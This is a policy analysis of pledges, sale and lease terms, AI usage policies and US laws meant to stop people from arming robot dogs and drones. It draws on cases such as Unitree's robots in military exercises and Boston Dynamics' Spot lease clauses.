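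Kharon examined procurement records from 2018 to May 2025 and found that at least eight of Unitree's university customers held licences for classified defence research and manufacturing. At least five were on American or Canadian export-control lists. Some or most of the purchases may have been harmless. Tongji University, which has bid for military contracts, spent $1.15 million on Unitree products in March 2025, including ten humanoids, and said they were for research and student training. Researchers in California have used a Unitree quadruped to map a forest.

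In autumn 2023, US Marines fitted a rocket launcher to a Unitree Go1 during an exercise. There is no sign that Unitree helped, so the exercise shows that soldiers can arm a robot without its maker's help.

The Chinese footage that drew the most attention came from Golden Dragon, a joint exercise with Cambodia in May 2024. According to the defence publisher Janes, China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) brought two robot dogs, weighing about 15 kg and 50 kg. The NZ Herald described the state broadcaster's video, in which a robot dog leads an infantry team and fires a rifle mounted on its back. Unitree's name is visible on the robot, which Martina identified as a modified version of the company's B1.

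That August, Unitree's marketing manager, Duke Huang, said the company had learned of the video from the internet "just like everyone else", according to *China's robotic dogs still a novelty to most*. He added that Unitree could not control what buyers did with a robot, but was thinking about how to prohibit military use in future. Unitree had promised almost two years earlier to review its customers' plans, and his remark suggests that it still had no working rule against military use.

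In April 2025 the PLA released a propaganda video titled "The Robot Dog's Time to Kill Has Come". It shows a quadruped firing a rifle at a target, with a close-up of the logo of Unitree's Go2. In July a vocational college in Chongqing posted pictures of a military training exercise with two armed Unitree quadrupeds, one carrying a rifle and the other a rocket launcher. State media reported that students, staff and a military training team had developed the demonstration together. The Chongqing case shows how a college's robot could end up in military training without any sale to the army.

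Unitree answered in a statement that it had always been a civilian robotics company and that third parties had made all the military modifications. *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers* (Sun, 2026) dates the statement to August 2025, while the timeline in *Chinese Robot Startup Unitree Gears Up for Market Debut* (Caixin, 2025) puts it on 2 September. On 3 September, a quadruped resembling Unitree's designs appeared in a military parade in Beijing, though the resemblance does not establish who made it. In November, Unitree went further and told The Wire China that it had no business with military-affiliated parties. Kharon's list of university customers makes that claim hard to accept, unless Unitree counts only military units as affiliated.

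### What the footage and the sales records prove

People have armed Unitree's robots, including Chinese soldiers, and Unitree does not deny it. Nobody has publicly shown that the company sold robots to the PLA or helped anyone fit a weapon. Kharon, which is critical of Unitree, writes that it remains unclear how the army got them. The army could have bought them from a shop.

The evidence for a closer connection is thin. The House committee wrote that one of Unitree's quadrupeds resembled the army's "Machine Wolf", an armed robot from a state-owned weapons group, and that this had "fueled speculation of technology sharing". It also stated that Unitree had signed a partnership in 2025 with Jianshe, a company involved in developing the Machine Wolf, but one of the articles it cites for this has "speculation" in its title. In April 2026 Kharon traced an indirect link, which is also weak evidence.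 Unitree had worked on a firefighting robot with the company Baweitong, which had signed a cooperation agreement with the Machine Wolf's maker a month earlier.

It is harder to establish what Unitree knew. Unitree says it learned of the Cambodian exercise from the internet, so after May 2024 it could not treat military arming as a remote possibility. Whether it knew of any particular plan before a sale is unknown and may remain so. Austin Wang, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Kharon that rules China introduced in March 2025 would make it illegal for Unitree to disclose what it knew about the army's use of its robots. Therefore, neither its silence nor the absence of any military reference in its 364-page share prospectus, which Sun read in full, is good evidence of whether it is guilty.

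Sun argues that Unitree "isn't really lying". In Sun's account, the Chinese state brings civilian technology to the army through tax breaks, official status, university purchasing and standards committees, and a company only has to respond to ordinary business incentives. This explains well how the army could have obtained the robots without an order or a contract, but it defends Unitree's conduct under the pledge less well. Unitree had promised to look into what its customers intended, and it could have done so with university buyers.

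The three main promises should be judged separately. There is no public evidence that Unitree broke its promise not to arm robots itself. Whether it kept its promise not to support others in doing so depends on whether selling to weapons researchers without asking questions counts as support. Its record on reviewing customers looks poor, but the pledge requires review only "when possible", so a breach would be difficult to prove.

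### What the Pentagon listing adds

In June 2026 the US Department of Defense put Unitree on its list of "Chinese military companies", after listing it briefly earlier in the year. In its *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), the department justified the listing on the grounds that Unitree was indirectly owned by and affiliated with the body that supervises China's state-owned companies, and that it had knowingly received government help as a "Little Giant", an official status that gives smaller specialized companies tax relief and cheaper finance. The House committee had cited the Cambodian exercise when it asked for the listing in May 2025, but Unitree's entry does not mention armed robots, so the listing is not an official finding that the company broke its pledge.

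The list names 188 companies, including the online retailer Alibaba and the carmaker BYD, so it is a poor test of whether any one of them has armed a robot (Stan, 2026, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*). Officials may have further, secret reasons for listing a company, but outsiders cannot judge a pledge by evidence they are not allowed to see. In August 2026 an appeals court ordered a lower court to reconsider the listing of the drone maker DJI because the judge had relied only on unclassified material (Chu, 2026, *US appeals court's order to reconsider DJI’s Pentagon listing*).

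The listing has modest direct effects. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been unable to sign or renew contracts directly with listed companies, but the listing does not freeze assets or automatically block exports, according to Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations*. The armed-robot footage did not visibly hurt Unitree's business either. More than half of the quadrupeds it sold from 2023 to 2025 were sold in 2025, after the Cambodian video had spread worldwide. Investors valued the company at about $9 billion before its shares began trading in August 2026. Low prices may explain the sales, and many buyers may never have heard of the pledge, but a company deciding whether to keep a similar promise will notice that any damage to Unitree's reputation did little harm to its business.

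### What other companies promise

Clearpath had made its own pledge in August 2014. It promised not to build weaponized robots that can attack without a person's decision, and called for an international ban on them. It also said it would keep working with military customers. The pledge covered fewer weapons than the 2022 letter, because it left out remotely controlled guns, but it was much clearer about who the customers were.

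In April 2022 the Chinese company DJI, the world's largest drone maker, gave up sales by suspending its business in Russia and Ukraine, and said it did not want anyone to use its drones in combat. Both armies kept flying DJI drones they got through resellers and volunteers. The suspension did little to disarm anyone, but outsiders could check whether DJI had kept its word by trying to place an order, which they can't do with a promise not to "support" others.

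When Skydio disowned limits on military arming in 2026, customers and cities that had trusted its reputation for restraint could not hold the company to that restraint. A pledge could require a year's public notice before a company withdraws, so that a police department or university has time to reconsider its purchases.

Jiren Parikh, as chief executive of Ghost Robotics, said the company would not tell government customers how to use its robots, but would sell only to the United States and allied governments. The company has shipped about 1,000 of its Vision 60 quadrupeds, mostly to military and government customers. It is stricter than Unitree about who can buy its robots, since anyone with a credit card can buy a small Unitree quadruped.

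Makers of humanoids differ just as widely. Agility, Boston Dynamics and Unitree are bound by the letter, but only as far as it binds any signatory. Figure, a Californian company, used its 2022 founding plan to rule out military or defence work for its humanoids, which excludes even unarmed jobs such as carrying supplies. Foundation, a San Francisco start-up, develops its Phantom humanoid for military as well as industrial work, and its founders argue that robots should replace soldiers in combat. A ban on a type of customer, like Figure's, is easier to verify than a ban on a type of use, because governments often publish what they buy.

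The letter does not appear to have gained or lost a signatory. In July 2026, ANYbotics still listed the original six on its website, including Unitree. The wording partly explains the lack of growth, since the companies invited others to make "similar pledges" but offered no way to join theirs. They also offered no way to remove a signatory.

### A checklist, applied to the 2022 letter

Anyone writing or judging a pledge can score it on five points, giving each point 0 for no commitment, 1 for a partial or unclear one, and 2 for one that an outsider could test. The 2022 letter scores 3 out of 10.

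| Point | What would earn a 2 | The 2022 letter | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | A list of models; a definition of "support"; a statement on sister companies and new owners | Covers robots and software, but leaves the key terms undefined | 1 |
| Exemptions | Every exempt customer and device by name, including armed forces, police and disrupters | One sentence on governments, with two possible readings | 1 |
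| Duty to vet buyers | Checks on all institutions and bulk buyers; the same duty for resellers; refusal of doubtful sales | A review of intended uses "when possible" | 1 |
| Outside checking | An independent auditor with access to sales records; yearly figures on reviews and refusals | None | 0 |
| Consequence of breach | No more sales or service to a customer who arms a robot; removal of a signatory that breaks its word | None | 0 |

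Outside checking deserves the most weight, because without it nobody can tell whether a company is honouring the other four. An auditor could take a sample of sales to universities and ask what the seller knew about each buyer. In China, secrecy rules might keep the auditor from learning what the army did with a robot, but the auditor could still inspect the seller's own checks. Rival companies are poor substitutes for an auditor because they have a commercial interest in the outcome. Boston Dynamics, which signed the letter alongside Unitree in 2022, warned Congress in 2026 that cheap Chinese robots would drive American companies out of the market.

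The argument for a weak pledge is that more companies will sign it. Unitree, which sold well over half of the world's quadruped robots by 2023, might have refused to sign a pledge that required an audit. Its signature at least gave journalists and legislators a public promise to compare with footage of its robots. But a company that signs a vague pledge gets the same credit as one that vets every customer. To reduce this problem, drafters could write a short promise that any manufacturer can sign and a separate commitment for those willing to have their sales records audited, then publish the two lists of signatories side by side.

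## Write terms of sale and software licences

A contract, unlike a pledge, lets a manufacturer cancel, sue or stop service when a customer arms the robot. Boston Dynamics' *An Ethical Approach to Mobile Robots in Our Communities*, which announced the 2022 letter, cites a weapons clause in the company's terms of sale as evidence that it opposed arming robots before the letter. The clause is only as effective as the company's power to act on a breach, which is much greater while the company still owns the robot.

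### What the Spot lease allows

Boston Dynamics both sells and leases Spot. Clause 8.2 of its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2025) prohibits the customer from using the robot as a weapon, "to enable any weapon", or intentionally to harm or intimidate a person or animal. The customer must also ensure that nobody else does so. A company that leases Spot therefore breaches the lease if its night guard straps a gun to the robot, even if its managers didn't know.

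This wording avoids a weakness of the Massachusetts and California bills because it does not depend on what the weapon's designer intended. A customer who uses a robot to threaten someone with a kitchen knife breaches it. The word "enable" may even cover using an unarmed Spot to find targets for a gun elsewhere. But Boston Dynamics does not define "weapon", so a bomb squad cannot tell from the lease whether it may mount a disrupter. Vagueness does less harm in a contract than in a criminal law, since a wrong guess does not risk prison and the customer can ask the company beforehand, though a police lawyer would want the answer in writing.

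Clause 7.10 also requires American police and other public-safety customers to adopt and publish a use policy before their first Spot arrives. The policy should address privacy, surveillance, civil rights and weaponization. They must also enrol in a training course. The clause does not give Boston Dynamics a right to approve the policy, and it does not require the policy to forbid weapons, although clause 8.2 forbids them anyway. Clause 7.10 mainly benefits residents, who are not parties to the lease and probably could not enforce it, but who can hold their police department to the published policy.

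Clause 7.9 lets the company inspect the robot during business hours on ten days' written notice, which gives any customer enough time to remove a gun first. A drafter could keep the ten-day notice for routine visits and allow inspection within a day when the company suspects a weapon.

Clause 10.8 is more useful because Boston Dynamics can invoke it without first catching a customer in breach. The customer is in default as soon as the company receives "credible information" that the customer is circumventing the law or a material term of the lease, or intends to. The company can act on an announced plan before anyone fits a weapon. But a resentful former employee or a business rival might supply the information, and the lease gives the customer no chance to answer it. A fairer clause would give the customer a few days to reply, with the robot switched off in the meantime.

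### One breach, from discovery to remedy

Suppose a security firm leases a Spot for two years and, after six months, fits it with a launcher for pepper balls. An employee sends Boston Dynamics a photograph. The company first has to identify the robot in the photograph. The robot's own data might help, but in clause 15 the customer agrees that the company may use that data for support and product improvement, and the clause does not mention investigating breaches. Drafters who want to use the data for investigations should add that purpose.

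A clear photograph is probably credible information, which would put the firm in default under clause 10.8. Using the armed robot would also be a material breach under clause 10.2, which has no grace period. The firm's lawyer would cite clause 10.4, which gives a customer thirty days to fix a failure to observe "any other material covenant". The word "other" suggests that clause 10.4 covers only what clause 10.2 leaves out. But clause 10.2 covers every term, so clause 10.4 would then cover nothing, and the lawyer could argue that the grace period must apply here. Adding the sentence "No grace period applies to a breach of clause 8.2" would settle the question.

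Boston Dynamics can now cancel the lease, demand the remaining eighteen months' rent at once and take the robot back. Clause 11 opens by requiring ten days' written notice, but clause 11.4 lets the company repossess the robot without notice, "wherever found, with or without legal process". A court would probably follow clause 11.4 because it is more specific. Even so, American law generally allows an owner to repossess property without a court order only if this causes no breach of the peace. If the firm locks the robot in its warehouse and refuses access, Boston Dynamics needs a court order.

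The firm could owe a large sum, because the lease adds together unpaid rent, future rent, the cost of recovering the robot and its replacement value. If Boston Dynamics has already recovered the robot and still claims its full value, a court might refuse part of the sum as a penalty, since Boston Dynamics would be claiming the same loss twice. Under clause 13.3, the firm could also owe Boston Dynamics for indirect losses, such as sales lost because of bad publicity. Neither side normally owes the other for such losses, but this protection does not apply to a breach of the weapons clause. The lease caps Boston Dynamics' total liability but not the firm's. If the launcher injures a passer-by who then sues Boston Dynamics, the firm must also cover that claim, except to the extent that Boston Dynamics was at fault.

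Under clause 9.3, equipment that anyone fixes to the robot becomes Boston Dynamics' property unless the parties agree otherwise. Read literally, this means the company would own a launcher mounted on the robot. The clause also mentions "Customer-owned payloads", which suggests that this result is not intended. A company that has promised not to arm its robots would do well to exclude weapons from such a clause expressly.

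All these remedies are at the company's "sole discretion". Neither the passer-by nor the city can make Boston Dynamics cancel the lease. A manufacturer could partly address this by promising in its pledge to enforce the weapons clause, and by publishing each year how many customers it has cut off.

### What the company loses in a sale

The current terms of sale, like the lease, are dated 11 December 2025. They contain nearly the same ban on weapons and the same duty for police to publish a policy, but the customer owns the robot from delivery.

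| | Lease | Sale |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the robot | Boston Dynamics | The customer |
| Use by other people | The customer must prevent it | The customer promises only its own good conduct |
| Inspection | On ten days' notice | No right |
| Acting on credible information about a plan | Yes | No such clause |
| Taking the robot back | Yes | No right |
| Software after a breach | Licence depends on compliance | Licence ends automatically; the company may disable functions |
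| Indirect losses | Customer liable | Customer liable |
| Passing the robot on | Only with written consent | No general restriction |

Boston Dynamics sells the robot but only licenses its software. Under clause 11.1, the licence ends "automatically and immediately" when the customer intentionally uses the robot as a weapon, and the company may then disable some or all of the robot's functions. On paper this is quicker than cancelling a lease, which takes ten days. The customer also loses the warranty, but that normally lasts only twelve months, so the owner of an older robot may have no warranty left to lose. Refusing repairs is probably the stronger sanction, because a walking robot that sometimes falls over will need parts, and the company has no duty to repair it outside the warranty or a service plan.

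Buyers also agree to follow Boston Dynamics' ethical principles, but the company wrote these mostly as promises about its own conduct, which a buyer can hardly break. For instance, it will not "authorize nor partner with" people who want to use its robots as weapons or autonomous targeting systems. The principles also describe the terms of use as forbidding targeting, but neither the lease nor the terms of sale mentions targeting by name. A drafter should list targeting among the things the customer must not do.

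### Spot's Rampage

The Brooklyn art collective MSCHF showed how hard such a clause can be to use. It had bought a Spot and put a paintball gun on its back. On 24 February 2021 it let members of the public take two-minute turns steering the robot over the internet and shooting at artworks in an empty gallery. The group called the event "Spot's Rampage" and wanted people to ask what such robots were really for, according to Digital Trends' *They strapped a paintball gun onto a Spot robot*.

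Boston Dynamics knew about the plan in advance. Michael Perry, its vice-president of business development, had suggested that MSCHF use Spot's arm to paint pictures, and later told the group that arming the robot was not a use the company wanted. According to The Art Newspaper's *Artist collective strap paintball gun to robot dog*, MSCHF claimed on its website that the company had offered it two more Spots for free if it removed the gun. The event went ahead, although the company publicly condemned any portrayal of its technology that "promotes violence, harm, or intimidation". When asked whether the project broke the terms of sale, Perry said this was "unclear" and that the company was looking at its legal options.

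Perry also told Digital Trends that the company could not switch off a robot remotely, but could penalise a breach by revoking the licence for that robot's serial number, which would cut it off from the server that supplies its updates. He added that the robot then "won't be active anymore", which is hard to reconcile with the lack of a remote switch unless he meant that the robot would stop working once it next needed the server. Spot failed to function correctly at the end of the event, according to The Conversation's *Is Spot a good dog*. MSCHF had told its audience to suspect a hidden override if that happened, but robots break down for many reasons, so the failure alone is no evidence that Boston Dynamics caused it.

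The company's hesitation is understandable, because nobody was in the room to be hurt and lawyers could have disputed whether a paintball gun is a weapon. The current terms leave the same doubt. A clause that forbids fitting "any device that launches a projectile, whether or not it can injure" would have covered the robot as soon as MSCHF attached the gun.

Publicity was the other obstacle to enforcement, and better wording would not have removed it. Matt Rayfield, a programmer at MSCHF, said that a shutdown would bring "a whole second wave of press" and would be great for the project. A company may decide that enforcing its terms would do it more harm than tolerating a breach, especially a harmless one. It would probably enforce them if a buyer mounted a rifle on the robot.

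Refusing a sale is easier. A few months earlier, Perry had turned down what he called a "pretty lucrative" order from a haunted house that wanted to use Spot to frighten visitors. He could refuse only because the haunted house had been open about its plan.

### What other sellers ask of their customers

Unitree's disclaimer for its robot dogs forbids unauthorized modification, which would cover most mounted guns. The stated consequence is that Unitree takes no responsibility for the resulting failures and damage. Users also promise not to support terrorism or weapons of mass destruction, or to use the robot for "any other military purposes that jeopardize national security and interests". The military clause does not cover a private person who mounts a pistol on the robot, because that person has no military purpose. Unitree also does not specify whose national security it means. If it means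 China's, a Chinese army exercise is unlikely to jeopardize it, so the Chinese soldiers filmed with armed Unitree robots may not have broken this promise.

Unitree does attach a consequence to another promise, on trade sanctions. Users subject to sanctions may be unable to register the robot or use its functions and services. The company could apply the same consequence to users who arm the robot.

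DJI's dealers agree not to sell drones to customers who "clearly plan" military use and not to help modify drones for it. DJI (2022) says it will stop doing business with any dealer who cannot keep to this. It also refuses after-sales service for drones identified as being in military use. Cutting off dealers could work well, because a dealer who depends on DJI products for income has far more to lose than a customer who has already paid. But the word "clearly" weakens the rule, because dealers can avoid learning of a customer's plans by not asking.

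For direct sales in the United States, DJI's *Terms of Sale* (2024) forbid customers to resell drones commercially. DJI's conditions for software developers are much broader. Without written approval, developers may not use its development kit for any activity in which the software's use or failure could lead to death, injury or damage. Any drone can fall and injure someone, so a literal reading would rule out most drone software. Such a clause gives a supplier grounds to act against an armed drone, but honest developers will learn to ignore it.

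Motorola Solutions' *Drone Addendum* (2025) is a better model. It requires the customer to ensure that nobody modifies the drones to weaponize them. The customer breaches the contract when someone fits a weapon, so the seller does not have to prove that anyone used it. The clause does not cover an unmodified drone flown into a crowd, so a good contract would forbid both fitting weapons and using the drone to cause harm.

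Parts suppliers can impose conditions too. Holybro, which makes drone components, refuses to sell to buyers who intend to build its products into a weapon or a military drone, according to its *Code of Conduct*. Its customers include people who build their own drones and never sign a contract with a manufacturer like DJI. But the policy works only if Holybro learns what the buyer intends.

### When an AI supplier withdraws its service

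A company that supplies an AI model over the internet can enforce its terms more easily than a company that has sold a robot, because the customer needs its servers each time they use the model. In January 2025 OpenAI cut off a hobbyist known as STS 3D, who had connected ChatGPT to a motorized rifle mount. In a video, the developer told the system that they were under attack from two directions, and the rifle fired what appeared to be blanks at nearby walls. OpenAI told the developer to stop because its policies forbade using its services to develop or use weapons, according to Tangermann's *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle*. It also revoked the developer's access to the interface that lets programs use its models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks developer who linked ChatGPT to weapons system*.

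OpenAI cut off the developer's access without going to court or inspecting the workshop. But this removed only the voice control. The developer kept the rifle and the mount, and could look for another model. The case is also weak evidence that suppliers can find such projects by themselves. OpenAI said it had identified the violation before journalists asked, but the video had already spread widely from Reddit, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret*. Suppliers would find it harder to notice a project that was never filmed.

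The current rules are at least as strict for ordinary users. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid "weapons development, procurement, or use" and expressly include conventional weapons. Users who break the rules may lose access but can appeal. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* addresses armed robots more directly. It forbids using the company's models to integrate weapons onto "drones, vehicles, or any unmanned or autonomous platforms", and also covers targeting and fire-control software. The company may respond to violations with anything from a warning to termination.

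Anthropic also has rules for unarmed machines. If a model steers a mobile robot near people without a human approving each action, a qualified person must be able to watch the robot and stop it at any time. The robot must also stop or stay in a safe state when it loses its connection to the service. The same rules cover equipment that operates an open flame. A weeding robot with a torch, which the state bills might treat as armed, would probably fall under these safety rules instead of Anthropic's weapons ban, and legislators could make the same distinction.

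OpenAI and Anthropic can both make exceptions for governments. OpenAI reviews police and national-security uses before approving them and may exempt particular partners under written terms. Anthropic may adapt its restrictions in contracts with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. Both policies make clear that exemptions are possible, while the sentence on governments in the robot makers' 2022 letter leaves readers to guess. But a city's residents cannot tell from the public policy what their police department may do. OpenAI has published one limit in its agreement with the Pentagon, a ban on using its technology to direct autonomous weapons systems. A city that buys an AI system for police robots could insist on publishing the equivalent clause in its contract.

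### When the robot changes hands

Suppose a university buys a Spot and later sells it to a small company, which mounts a gun on it. The university owned the robot and was free to sell it. The small company signed no contract with Boston Dynamics, so Boston Dynamics cannot sue it for breaking the weapons clause.

It could try to recover from the university instead, but the university promised only that it would not itself misuse the robot. The terms do make a customer responsible for claims that arise if it resells the robot "for ultra-hazardous uses", meaning activities that can reasonably be expected to cause severe injury or death. Mounting a gun on the robot might qualify. But the word "for" suggests that the university is responsible only if it knew the purpose of the sale, which an ordinary second-hand seller does not.

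A lease would have produced a different result. If a customer sells a leased Spot, Boston Dynamics still owns the robot and can generally demand it back from whoever has it, including a buyer who never signed an agreement with the company.

The software licence only partly restricts a second owner. Boston Dynamics keeps title to the software when it sells a robot, and the licence forbids the first buyer to transfer it. Under those terms, the second owner has a robot but no permission to run its software. Boston Dynamics could argue that the second owner infringes its copyright, a claim that doesn't depend on the second owner having signed the licence. The second owner could reply that whoever buys a robot also buys the copy of the software that makes it walk, with the right to use it. A judge might find that persuasive, particularly if Boston Dynamics had known about second-hand sales for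 years and not objected.

The copyright argument also applies equally to a second owner who only inspects pipes with the robot, so the company would be using a rule against unlicensed software to punish someone for arming a robot. The right to disable functions is doubtful too, because it rests on the first buyer's consent. Disabling a robot whose owner never agreed could expose Boston Dynamics to a claim for damages.

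Boston Dynamics' influence over a robot's second owner depends on what that owner needs from the company. If the owner wants updates, repairs or an account, Boston Dynamics can ask them to sign its terms first. An owner who keeps the robot offline and finds spare parts elsewhere doesn't need to deal with the company. Withholding security updates from an armed robot doesn't disarm it, and may make it easier for someone else to hijack.

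Some sellers try to bind later owners without a signature. Unitree treats anyone who uses its robot as having accepted the disclaimer, and Skydio treats use of its drones as acceptance of its terms. This could help if every new user has to confirm the terms on a screen, but it is much weaker if the terms are only on a website that the second owner has never visited. Skydio may also change its terms at any time, so it could later remove a ban on weapons that binds its customers now.

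A better solution is to include resale terms in the first contract. The buyer would agree to sell the robot only to someone who signs the same weapons clause, to send the manufacturer the new owner's name, and to pay for the consequences if it does neither. In return, the manufacturer would give a free software licence to each new owner who signs the clause, so that honest buyers have a reason to register. Boston Dynamics already restricts some resales, though it does so to protect its prices. A university that bought Spot at an academic discount must repay the discount or wait two years before selling to a non-academic institution.

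The objection is that such conditions burden thousands of harmless second-hand sales to prevent a few dangerous ones. One more form is a small burden when selling a robot as expensive as Spot, but many private sellers of cheap quadrupeds would ignore it, and the manufacturer would rarely find it worthwhile to sue them. A manufacturer of cheap robots would do better to ask new owners to accept the terms when they first register the robot, and to lease its larger models to the customers it trusts least.

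## Check what the law already forbids

A criminal ban would also bind the second-hand owners whom sales contracts don't, but legislators need to know what existing law covers before they draft one. In the United States, that depends largely on whether the robot flies and whether it carries a gun or a bomb. Federal law and several state laws forbid flying an armed drone, and possessing a home-made bomb is usually a serious federal crime. Far fewer rules apply to a four-legged robot carrying a rifle that its owner bought legally.

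### Federal aviation law

Three years after Haughwout's video, Congress passed the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018. Section 363, a note in Title 49 of the U.S. Code, forbids operating a drone that is "equipped or armed with a dangerous weapon" unless the head of the FAA has authorized it. The penalty is civil, so a violation of section 363 cannot by itself lead to prison or a criminal record. The act sets the maximum at $25,000 per violation, but the current figure is probably somewhat higher because federal agencies regularly raise such limits for inflation.

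Congress took the definition of a dangerous weapon from the law on weapons in federal buildings. The FAA's warning to drone owners, *Drones and Weapons, A Dangerous Mix*, applies the term to anything that people use to kill or seriously injure someone, or that could easily do so. Its examples are guns, bombs, fireworks and flamethrowers.

This definition depends on what the object can do, whereas the one in Massachusetts bill H.5444 depends on what its designer intended. A kitchen knife taped to a drone therefore probably counts, and a flamethrower counts even if the seller advertises it for clearing weeds. H.5444 names irritants, but this definition may not cover a drone that sprays pepper spray, because pepper spray rarely kills or seriously injures anyone.

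A farmer who wants to burn weeds from the air can ask the FAA for authorization. Section 363 sets no criteria for granting it. The section also doesn't exempt police, so they would have to apply too. Residents may find it hard to learn whether their police department has applied. The 2018 Act required the FAA to publish its authorizations for government drone flights within 30 days, but that requirement lapsed by 30 September 2023 at the latest.

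Section 363 also applies only to operating an armed drone, so someone can build, sell or own one without violating it. The FAA generally doesn't regulate flights inside buildings, and it has no authority over machines that walk or roll.

### Federal firearms and explosives law

Federal firearms law mainly regulates who may own a gun and which weapons need special registration. It has no general rule about what a lawful owner may attach a gun to. An adult with a clean record can buy an ordinary rifle and bolt it to a four-legged robot without committing a federal firearms offence.

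Federal law bars people convicted of serious crimes, unlawful drug users and people under certain domestic-violence orders from possessing a gun, whether or not it is mounted on a robot. Bombs, grenades and rockets are "destructive devices", and possessing an unregistered one can bring up to ten years in prison. A company that sold robots with guns attached would need a federal dealer's licence and would have to run background checks on its buyers. Federal law therefore covers the commercial sale of gun-carrying robots better than it covers a hobbyist who mounts a legally bought gun on a legally bought robot at home.

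Some robots might also count as machine guns. Federal law defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot automatically by a single function of the trigger. In 2004 the federal firearms bureau, ATF, ruled that an electrically powered Minigun meets this definition, treating the operator's switch as the trigger. By the same reasoning, a robot that keeps firing its rifle after one tap on a screen could be an illegal machine gun, but one that fires once per tap would not be. However, the Supreme Court read the definition narrowly in 2024, holding that a rifle fitted with a bump stock, which helps the shooter fire rapidly, is not a machine gun. A drafter therefore can't count on ATF's reasoning to cover robots.

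State laws also prohibit assault, threats, reckless endangerment and firing a gun in a built-up area, whether or not anyone is holding the gun. Many states forbid spring guns, which fire when someone trips a wire, and a prosecutor might apply such a law to a robot that fires without a person deciding to. Laws on carrying guns in public are less certain to apply. Many concern a gun on or near a person's body or in a vehicle, so a court would have to decide whether someone who steers a four-legged robot remotely is "carrying" the rifle mounted on it.

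### State statutes on armed drones

The laws against armed drones in Nevada, North Carolina, Oregon and Wisconsin apply to private persons as well as police, though The Verge Today described them only as bans on police use. Virginia's rule, section 19.2-60.1 of its code, is the only one limited to police. Florida's section 330.411 forbids any person to possess or operate a drone with an attached weapon.

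| Law | Who is bound | Forbidden act | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon, section 837.365 | Everyone, with exceptions | Operating a drone that can fire a projectile, or one designed or modified to cause serious injury | Class A misdemeanor; a felony in aggravated cases |
| Oregon, section 837.995 | Anyone who possesses or controls a drone | Making it fire at an aircraft in the air, or trying to | Class A felony |
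| Nevada, section 493.106 | Any "person" | Weaponizing a drone, or operating a weaponized one | Category D felony; category C for a person who arms the drone and discharges the weapon |
| North Carolina, section 14-401.24 | Any person | Possessing or using a drone with a weapon attached | Class E felony |
| Wisconsin, section 941.292 | Everyone except armed forces on duty | Operating a weaponized drone | Class H felony, up to six years |
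| New York, section 280.05 | Everyone except government staff on duty and some lawful users | Operating a drone in a "nefarious manner" | Class A misdemeanor |
| Illinois, SB3930 (a bill) | Private persons and companies | Equipping a drone with a weapon, or using one on it | Class A misdemeanor; a felony if someone is hurt |

These laws differ over when the offence begins. In Nevada, it begins when someone fits a weapon to a drone, even if the drone never flies. The Nevada Legislature's *AB239* introduced the ban in 2015. A conviction carries one to four years in prison and a fine of up to $5,000, according to Shouse Law Group's *Nevada drone laws*. The statutory section does not define "weaponize", so it leaves open the questions about kitchen knives and weeding torches that the newer bills are meant to settle.

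Nevada's tougher penalty applies to a person "who weaponizes" the drone and "who discharges the weapon", under the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Unmanned aerial vehicles*. If one man fits the gun and his friend flies the drone and shoots, neither meets both conditions. The friend is guilty only of the lesser offence, unless prosecutors can treat the two men as accomplices or charge the shooting itself as assault. Replacing the first condition with "who violates subsection 1" would fix this flaw.

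The Oregon Revised Statutes' *Weaponized unmanned aircraft systems* covers only operating the drone or causing someone else to operate it, but it sets a lower bar for guilt. It applies to anyone who does so "intentionally, knowingly or recklessly", which may include someone who flies a borrowed drone while ignoring an obvious risk that it can shoot. The first part of the ban covers any drone capable of firing a bullet or projectile, whatever its purpose. On its face, this includes a drone that shoots seed pods into burned ground, unless one of the section's exceptions applies.

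Oregon's legislators also gave up some coverage. Until 2017 the offence included operating a drone in a way that made it "function as a dangerous weapon", which could have covered ramming. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 3047* (2017) replaced this wording. The section now covers only drones that fire projectiles and drones "specifically designed or modified" to cause serious injury. Someone who flies an ordinary camera drone into a neighbour's face no longer commits this offence, though he has probably committed an assault. Shooting at an aircraft in flight is a much more serious crime. The Oregon Revised Statutes' *Crimes involving unmanned aircraft systems* makes both the act and an unsuccessful attempt Class A felonies.

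The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3930* (2026), a newer bill that has been pending since February, would forbid private persons to equip a drone with any lethal or non-lethal weapon. Arming the drone would be a misdemeanor, or a felony if someone suffers bodily harm, great bodily harm or death. This is fairer to a harmless hobbyist than the Massachusetts minimum of 18 months, and it still gives police a reason to act early. They could seize the drone and its weapon if they had probable cause to believe someone had used it in violation of the act. But the ban applies to a person "operating a drone", so someone who arms drones for others but never flies them could argue that it doesn't cover them.

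States can pass such laws even though the federal government controls the airspace. In a 2015 fact sheet, the FAA gave bans on attaching firearms to drones as an example of laws that normally fall within state powers. A state law regulating flight paths would be harder to defend in court. SB3930 includes a clause preserving the FAA's authority, which has no drawback and may prevent a court case.

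### New York's new drone offence

New York's drone law, which took effect on 25 August 2026, only partly concerns weapons. The New York State Senate's *Unlawful use of a drone* (2026) makes it a crime to operate a drone in a "nefarious manner" or to fly one over prohibited space without approval. The New York State Association of Chiefs of Police's *Unlawful Use of a Drone and Law Enforcement Drone Mitigation Authority* (2026) lists what counts as nefarious, including committing a crime with the drone, harassing someone, smuggling goods into a prison and recklessly creating a risk of injury.

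One item on the list comes close to a weapons ban. It covers operating a drone while knowing that it is equipped, modified or operated to discharge, drop, spray or release something, if this creates a "substantial risk" of hurting people, damaging property or hindering emergency services. It doesn't require an up-to-date list of weapons or proof of what a designer intended. An operator could be prosecuted for flying a crop sprayer over a crowd, but not over an empty field.

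It is less clear whether the wording covers a drone that carries a loaded pistol but doesn't fire it. A prosecutor would argue that the equipment itself creates the risk. The defence would reply that the risk has to come from a discharge, and that none was planned. Adding "or carries a loaded firearm" would settle the question. The law also doesn't cover an armed drone on a workbench, because every version of the offence requires someone to operate it.

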